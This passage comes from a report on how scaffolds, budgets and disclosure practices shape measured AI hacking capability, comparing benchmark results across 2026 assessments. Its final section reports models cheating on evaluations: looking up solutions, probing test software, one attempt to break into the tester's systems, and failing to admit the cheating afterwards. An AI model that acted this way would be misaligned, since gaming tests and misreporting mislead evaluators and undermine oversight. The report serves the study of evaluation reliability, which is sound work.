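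| Main model | GAIA, ReAct | GAIA, DeReAct | SWE-bench, ReAct | SWE-bench, DeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The gain falls from about 7 points with the weakest model to roughly zero with the strongest. Saturation can't explain this, because Opus 4.5 still failed more than a third of the tasks.

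Opus, the stronger model, may have gained less from the scaffold because it made fewer of the mistakes that the scaffold was built to catch. In the GAIA logs, the critic blocked 28% of Qwen3's commands but only 1% of Opus's. In the SWE-bench logs, the context manager rejected 93% of Qwen3's claims to have finished and 20% of Opus's. Deng and colleagues proposed the same mechanism for hacking agents, and Vohra and colleagues measured it more directly.

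A scaffold can also lower a strong model's score if it relies on a weaker model. The critic was always Claude Haiku 4.5, which is weaker than Opus, and at first Haiku was the context manager too. In that role it lowered Opus's GAIA score by 3 to 5 points, depending on how much history Opus could see. Using a second copy of Opus as the context manager turned the loss into a gain of 1 point. The loss came from the weak supervisor, but someone who had tested only the original version might have concluded that supervision itself harms strong models.

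The two GAIA studies conflict less than they seem to. Vohra and colleagues kept the main model's prompting style the same and changed only the supervision around it. Starace's gaps on the harder questions for the three leading models all came from comparisons with the ReAct agent, which had different tools. Together, they suggest that extra supervision helps strong models little, but better tools may still help them a lot.

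### What a scaffold can compute

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, offers an explanation of why scaffolds help and when a model can do without one. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) compares a model working alone with the same model inside a procedure that calls it many times and stores information between calls.

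Their main example is finding a route. Given N points joined by one-way links, the task is to decide whether any route leads from a given start to a given target. Checking whether one point links directly to another is trivial, because the model only has to look it up. A scaffold can solve the whole problem with such lookups. It keeps a list of the points it has reached, asks the model which others they link to, adds those to the list, and stops when it reaches the target or runs out of new points. This takes at most N² questions, or a million for 1,000 points.

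A model working alone has to answer from the full map. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps each time it produces a word. Theorists place the problems such a model can solve within a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, and most theorists believe that NL contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no amount of training would let a transformer working alone solve every route-finding problem.

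The result still holds if the model writes out some reasoning first, as long as the length of that reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A fixed-depth circuit could then check every possible reasoning text at once, because there are so few. With a two-symbol alphabet and an input of length 1,000, ten symbols of reasoning allow only 1,024 texts. A thousand symbols would allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too many for the argument to work.

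This limits what the theorem implies for hacking tests. Current models often write thousands of words of reasoning, far more than the theorem covers. The ReAct agent is also a scaffold in this sense, since it calls the model repeatedly and stores the results. With a terminal, it can write and run a route-finding program itself. The theorem therefore explains why some scaffold is better than none, but it doesn't show that an elaborate scaffold can do anything a ReAct agent cannot.

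### Training a model to replace its scaffold

Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to do what its scaffold does. They put a tiny model inside a search procedure, recorded the searches, and trained a second model on the records. The tasks were writing correctly nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target.

A second model of the same size never matched the first model with its scaffold, and more data, longer training and different formats made little difference. Larger models came closer, and the largest matched and then overtook the scaffolded model. With a simpler scaffold, which deleted the last few symbols after an error, a model of the same size could match the scaffolded model on familiar kinds of problem.

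Longer reasoning had a similar effect. The researchers trained models to work through arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps to evaluate. Models that had learned to write out only the first few steps did badly without a scaffold, while those that had learned 19 or 20 did as well alone as with one. The scaffold had a large advantage in this test because it checked each proposed step against the correct one.

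The last experiments used competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. On its own, the model solved about 31% of the problems. A scaffold that generated many solutions and merged them in stages raised this to 43.6% with 85 calls to the model. A copy of the model trained on records of the scaffold levelled off near 36%. A trained version with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion beat the original model with the scaffold.

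This fits the observation that newer models in simple agents overtake older models in elaborate ones. But the larger model is compared with a smaller model that has a scaffold, so the larger model might still benefit from one too.

The same paper also tested QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write mathematical proofs. Versions of the merging scaffold that made up to seven calls gave it no clear benefit, but a version that made 40 calls, with three levels of merging and three branches at each, did. Tests of only the smaller versions would have suggested that the model was too strong to benefit from scaffolding. Hacking studies that compare several small scaffolds could lead to the same mistake.

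Testing only the smaller versions would have wrongly suggested that this model no longer benefited from scaffolding. Hacking studies that compare several small scaffolds could be misleading in the same way.

### Strong models building scaffolds for weaker ones

Human engineers built most of the scaffolds covered so far. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had strong models build scaffolds for weaker ones. The tasks were 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each strong model could see 5% of the questions with their answers and could write any prompts, checks or programs, but it could not retrain the weaker model.

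Five builders made scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| Model receiving the scaffold | Score without scaffold | Average score with scaffold | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 75.0% | 26.2 | 51% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.1% | 87.1% | 11.0 | 46% | 2.1 |

The stronger model gained less than half as many points. Qian and colleagues attribute this to headroom, the distance between the starting score and 100%. Headroom and gain had a correlation of 0.75 across all the tests. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a low starting score increases both numbers. But the table also shows that the scaffolds removed about half of the errors in both cases, which supports the headroom explanation.

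Whether the gain from scaffolding shrinks here depends on how it is measured. It falls sharply in points, moderately as an odds ratio and hardly at all as a share of errors. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five scaffolds on very small models, and its data could also support conflicting claims about whether stronger models gain more or less, depending on the method of calculation. The choice of scaffold still made a large practical difference. Even with the largest model, which had 4.7 billion parameters, the other four scaffolds scored between 0.075 and 0.819 below the best.

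Scaffolds sometimes lowered scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored lower with a scaffold than without one in 9 of 20 comparisons, mostly on tests where it was already doing well, while GPT-5.4-mini never scored lower with one. Extra rules and prompts can make a strong model get questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

Many of the gains are weak evidence of hidden ability in the weaker model, because the scaffold often answered the questions itself. In one run, Opus 4.7 wrote a program that scored 87.9% by answering every question with code and fixed rules, so GPT-5.4-mini contributed nothing to the score. The results from Riegler and colleagues' vulnerability finder are similarly ambiguous, because most of the discoveries came from hand-written patterns.

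Where the ability comes from matters less for estimates of risk. Scaffolds improved when the builder was a stronger model or spent longer reasoning, and builders needed only about five rounds of testing on average. If the same holds for hacking, an existing model's elicitation gap could grow after its release, as newer models become available to build scaffolds for it. A score that was close to the best anyone could achieve when it was published might later understate what the model can do.

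## What published cyber assessments disclose about their scaffolds

To judge whether a model's score is near its limit, a reader needs to know which scaffold the tester used, whether anyone tuned it for security work, how long each attempt could run and how many attempts the agent had. Cyber assessments published in 2026 differ widely in how much of this they disclose.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is one of the most candid assessments. The company published it in November with its first open-weight model (one that anyone can download). UK AISI gives detailed budgets for its April tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), lists some of the company's settings for the same model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles results from about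 15 cyber tests, including several from OpenAI's system cards.

| Assessment | Scaffold | Tuned for security? | Limit per attempt | Attempts per task | Statement about underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, by Reflection | Mirror, the company's own | No | 1,000 commands | – | A stronger scaffold would probably raise the score |
| Mythos Preview, by UK AISI | – | – | 2.5 million tokens on easier CTF tasks, 50 million on harder ones, 100 million on ranges | 5 on CTF tasks, 10 on the main range | More tokens would probably raise the score |
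| GPT-5.5 and others, by UK AISI in May | Simple, to match earlier years | – | 2.5 million tokens on CTF tasks, 100 million on ranges | 10 on the main range | The cap and the simple scaffold both lower the result |
| Mythos Preview, by Anthropic, from *Section 3* | Includes a "think" tool | – | – | Single-attempt score | – |
| OpenAI's models, from Epoch AI | Includes web browsing | – | – | 16 on CTF tasks and ranges | – |

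A dash means the cited account does not give the setting. The last two rows rely on second-hand accounts, so the developers' full reports may disclose more.

### A general scaffold on 50 hacking challenges

Reflection tested Beam on 50 CTF challenges from Irregular. Forty test single skills, and the other ten come from CyScenarioBench, a set of long attacks with many stages. Irregular keeps the challenges private, so Beam could not have memorised the solutions.

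Reflection writes that the score depends on the scaffold as much as on the model, and that a stronger scaffold would probably raise it. The company still concludes that Beam's hacking ability is "competent but clearly bounded", because success drops sharply from the medium to the hard challenges. No model in the comparison solved more than six of the 14 hard challenges. Reflection also thinks Mirror is unlikely to explain the poor results on CyScenarioBench, because those challenges are long and complex.

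That last argument is weak, since PentestGPT v2's lead over older systems on GOAD suggests that a better scaffold can help on long tasks.

Beam's results also hint that the test understated what the model could do. Beam solved only nine of the 14 easy challenges, while most of the models solved all or nearly all of them. Lack of skill seems an unlikely reason, since Beam solved the second-highest number of hard challenges. Mirror may have mishandled the five easy challenges Beam failed, or Beam may have refused them, since Reflection trained it to refuse some hacking requests. Solving those five would have raised its score by 10 percentage points. If refusals were the cause, the score would be a poor guide to risk, because an attacker can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

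Reflection rates Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", largely because Beam did about as well as comparable open models. If every model ran in the Mirror scaffold, its faults may have lowered all their scores, and the comparison would then be a fairer guide to Beam's ability than its score alone. But a scaffold can affect some models more than others. In Peng and colleagues' tests, which of two hacking systems scored higher depended on the model.

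### Budgets, attempts and versions

In UK AISI's April account of Mythos Preview, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a network attack, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The account gives the number of runs and the token limit for each group of models, but its text doesn't name the scaffold. In related tests, McFadyen and colleagues at the institute used a ReAct-style agent.

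The institute's score for Mythos Preview also changed between two reports. In April, it reported that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level CTF tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5 from the institute's later assessment. The 4.4-point difference between the two Mythos Preview scores is larger than the 2.8-point difference between the two models. New runs, a revised set of tasks or a different version of Mythos Preview could each explain the change.

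OpenAI's CTF scores count repeated attempts, which makes them hard to compare with either of the other developers' scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs each task 16 times and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the most favourable 12 of the 16 runs, the figure is really pass@16, because the best set will include a success whenever there is one. An agent with an independent 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would have a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@12 of 72% and a pass@16 of 81%. OpenAI also changed its CTF set-up between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI treats the results before and after the change as two separate tests.

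Repeated attempts bring a score closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, so OpenAI's method probably leaves a smaller elicitation gap than a single-attempt score would. But repeated attempts don't help if the scaffold lacks a necessary tool, because all 16 runs would fail for the same reason.

A reader also needs to know which version of a model the tester used. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity safeguards added to Fable. A hacking test of Fable would partly measure those safeguards. An earlier version, Fable 5, scored zero on Cybench because of refusals.

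### When the test runs out

In 2024, no scaffold that Zhang, Perry and colleagues tried got a model past 20% on Cybench. By April 2026, Mythos Preview needed only one attempt to solve each task Anthropic gave it. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints (*Section 3*), but Mythos Preview would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed the other five. GPT-5.5's 94.0% in Kassianik and colleagues' tests was also close to the maximum.

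Scaffolding gains necessarily shrink on a saturated test, because no scaffold can raise a score of 100%. That is almost no evidence about harder tasks. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, so a better scaffold could still raise its score.

Saturated tests hide differences between models as well as between scaffolds. Many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, and the two models looked about equally good. Some of these early comparisons also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found large gaps between the models on newer tests such as ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. When Epoch AI combined all its tests into one index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

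The problem extends well beyond Cybench. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that Armadin's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that his team considered those tests "totally saturated" by late 2025. If he is right, a specialist company's scaffold may have reached the top of these tests with weaker models, months before Mythos Preview did, which would be evidence of a large elicitation gap in the scores that developers were publishing at the time. But this is a vendor's claim, and Constantin's article gives no scores to check it against.

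Some tests saturate well below 100% because some of their tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 real vulnerabilities, but its designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of them can be exploited in the way the test requires. If the practical maximum were 65%, a model that scored 60% would have solved 92% of what was possible, and a better scaffold could raise its score by at most five percentage points rather than 40.

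### Scores in the middle

The near-ceiling reading yields a real prediction only when scores are well below the test's practical maximum, as they are on CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an older model.

The published scores can't show whether 29.2% is close to the most that Mythos Preview can do. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that different developers' scores are comparable, so it is reasonable to rank the models, but every score could still be far below what the models can do.

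Gemini 3 Pro's zero on CyScenarioBench reveals little about the model's limit, because the benchmark counts only complete runs. An agent that finishes nearly every step scores the same as one that fails at the first. The zero could mean that Gemini lacked several necessary skills, or that one fault in the scaffold stopped it each time. UK AISI avoids this problem in The Last Ones by also publishing the average number of steps completed.

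The most useful evidence in these assessments is UK AISI's plot of progress against token budget for The Last Ones. It counts against the near-ceiling reading because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit in April. Reflection admits that its scaffold lowered the score but doesn't estimate by how much. UK AISI's earlier two-week experiment measured what better scaffolding could add, but only for an unnamed model.

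This evidence will become more important with newer tests, on which agents still have room to improve. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two tests based on real software. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 920 real vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects. An agent must find the flaw, trigger it to prove it is real, and repair the code without breaking anything else. Agents were good at repairs but often failed to find or trigger the flaw. They can keep retrying until they reach a limit on cost or time, so a score means little unless the tester also reports that limit.

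### An audit of evaluation papers

Poor disclosure is also common outside security. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched for papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested a named language model in medicine, law, coding, education or science, but not security. They found 18,574 papers and could analyse the full text of 4,766, using a language model to extract details.

Gringras and Salahshoor could work out which settings applied to the model in 3,052 of the papers, and only 36 of these (1.2%) reported every one. The share was higher in 2026, at 3.0%. Most papers (72%) described their prompts, but only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools stated whether it had access to any. Compared with these papers, Reflection and UK AISI disclose an unusual amount.

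The audit's best-known result concerns old models, not scaffolds. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the strongest model in each of 12,668 papers with the strongest one available when the tests took place. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is roughly 8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this index.

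The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Most papers don't report when their tests were run, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that did give a usable date, the median lag was only 3.52 points.

The lag cannot show whether a paper used a good scaffold, because the index gives a model the same number whatever software surrounds it. In the notation S(m, s, b, T), the lag depends on the choice of m, while the elicitation gap depends on how much a tester could gain by changing s and b. A test of GPT-5.5 on its release day with a limit of ten turns would have no lag but might badly understate the model's ability, while a test of GPT-4 today in an excellent scaffold would have a large lag and perhaps a small elicitation gap. The two are easy to confuse because Gringras and Salahshoor use the term "publication elicitation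 gap" to cover both outdated models and undisclosed settings.

They also illustrate how poor settings could compound. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine successive downgrades to reach 9.9%. The scaffold downgrade removes almost half of the remaining score, but that step also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the weaker Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Six of the nine steps are estimates from loosely related results. Multiplying the steps also assumes that their effects are independent, but the parts of Palisade's InterCode-CTF agent could partly compensate for one another. The example shows that settings could matter a great deal, but it does not measure how much they do.

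### Scores that are too high

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, unlike a weak scaffold or a small budget. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's hacking tasks. Cheating here means reaching the goal by a shortcut that breaks the task's rules or goes outside its scope. For example, some models searched the internet for solutions or probed the testing software for the answer.

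UK AISI used a language model to review the agents' reasoning and actions for attempted cheating. It plots a rate for each model but gives no overall rate in the text. The true rates may be higher, because the reviewing model can miss cases. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, which the institute takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

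Successful cheating would be difficult to detect from the score alone, because a matching flag shows that the agent obtained the right string but not how. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable, since models often failed to acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

UK AISI has staff read the transcripts for its published results, and to the best of its knowledge, none of the successes it has reported came from cheating. Cheating is therefore unlikely to have inflated its scores substantially, though staff may have missed some cases. Reflection ran its private challenges on machines without internet access, so Beam could not have looked up the solutions, but the company's account of these tests doesn't mention any review of how Beam obtained its flags.

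Cheating also complicates the usual advice to give agents more attempts. If an agent had a 2% chance per run of obtaining a flag by undetected cheating, that would add at most 2 points to its single-attempt score, but over 16 independent runs it would have a 28% chance of being credited with solving a task it cannot do. Web access and longer runs may also create more opportunities to cheat. Testers who try harder to bring out a model's ability therefore need to check its successes more carefully, or the score may no longer be a lower bound on that ability.

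Attempted cheating can also lower a score if the agent wastes its budget on shortcuts that fail. In one case, UK AISI had misconfigured a task so that it could not be solved legitimately. The model tried to get into the institute's testing systems by running code on an outside service. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

A single test can contain some errors that understate a model's ability and others that overstate it. The security company Endor Labs ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code on 200 tasks that measure whether a model writes secure code, which is a different skill from hacking. Fable 5 lost points because it ran out of time on more tasks than any other model and scaffold pairing the company had tested. Endor Labs also confirmed that the model had cheated on 38 of the 200 tasks.
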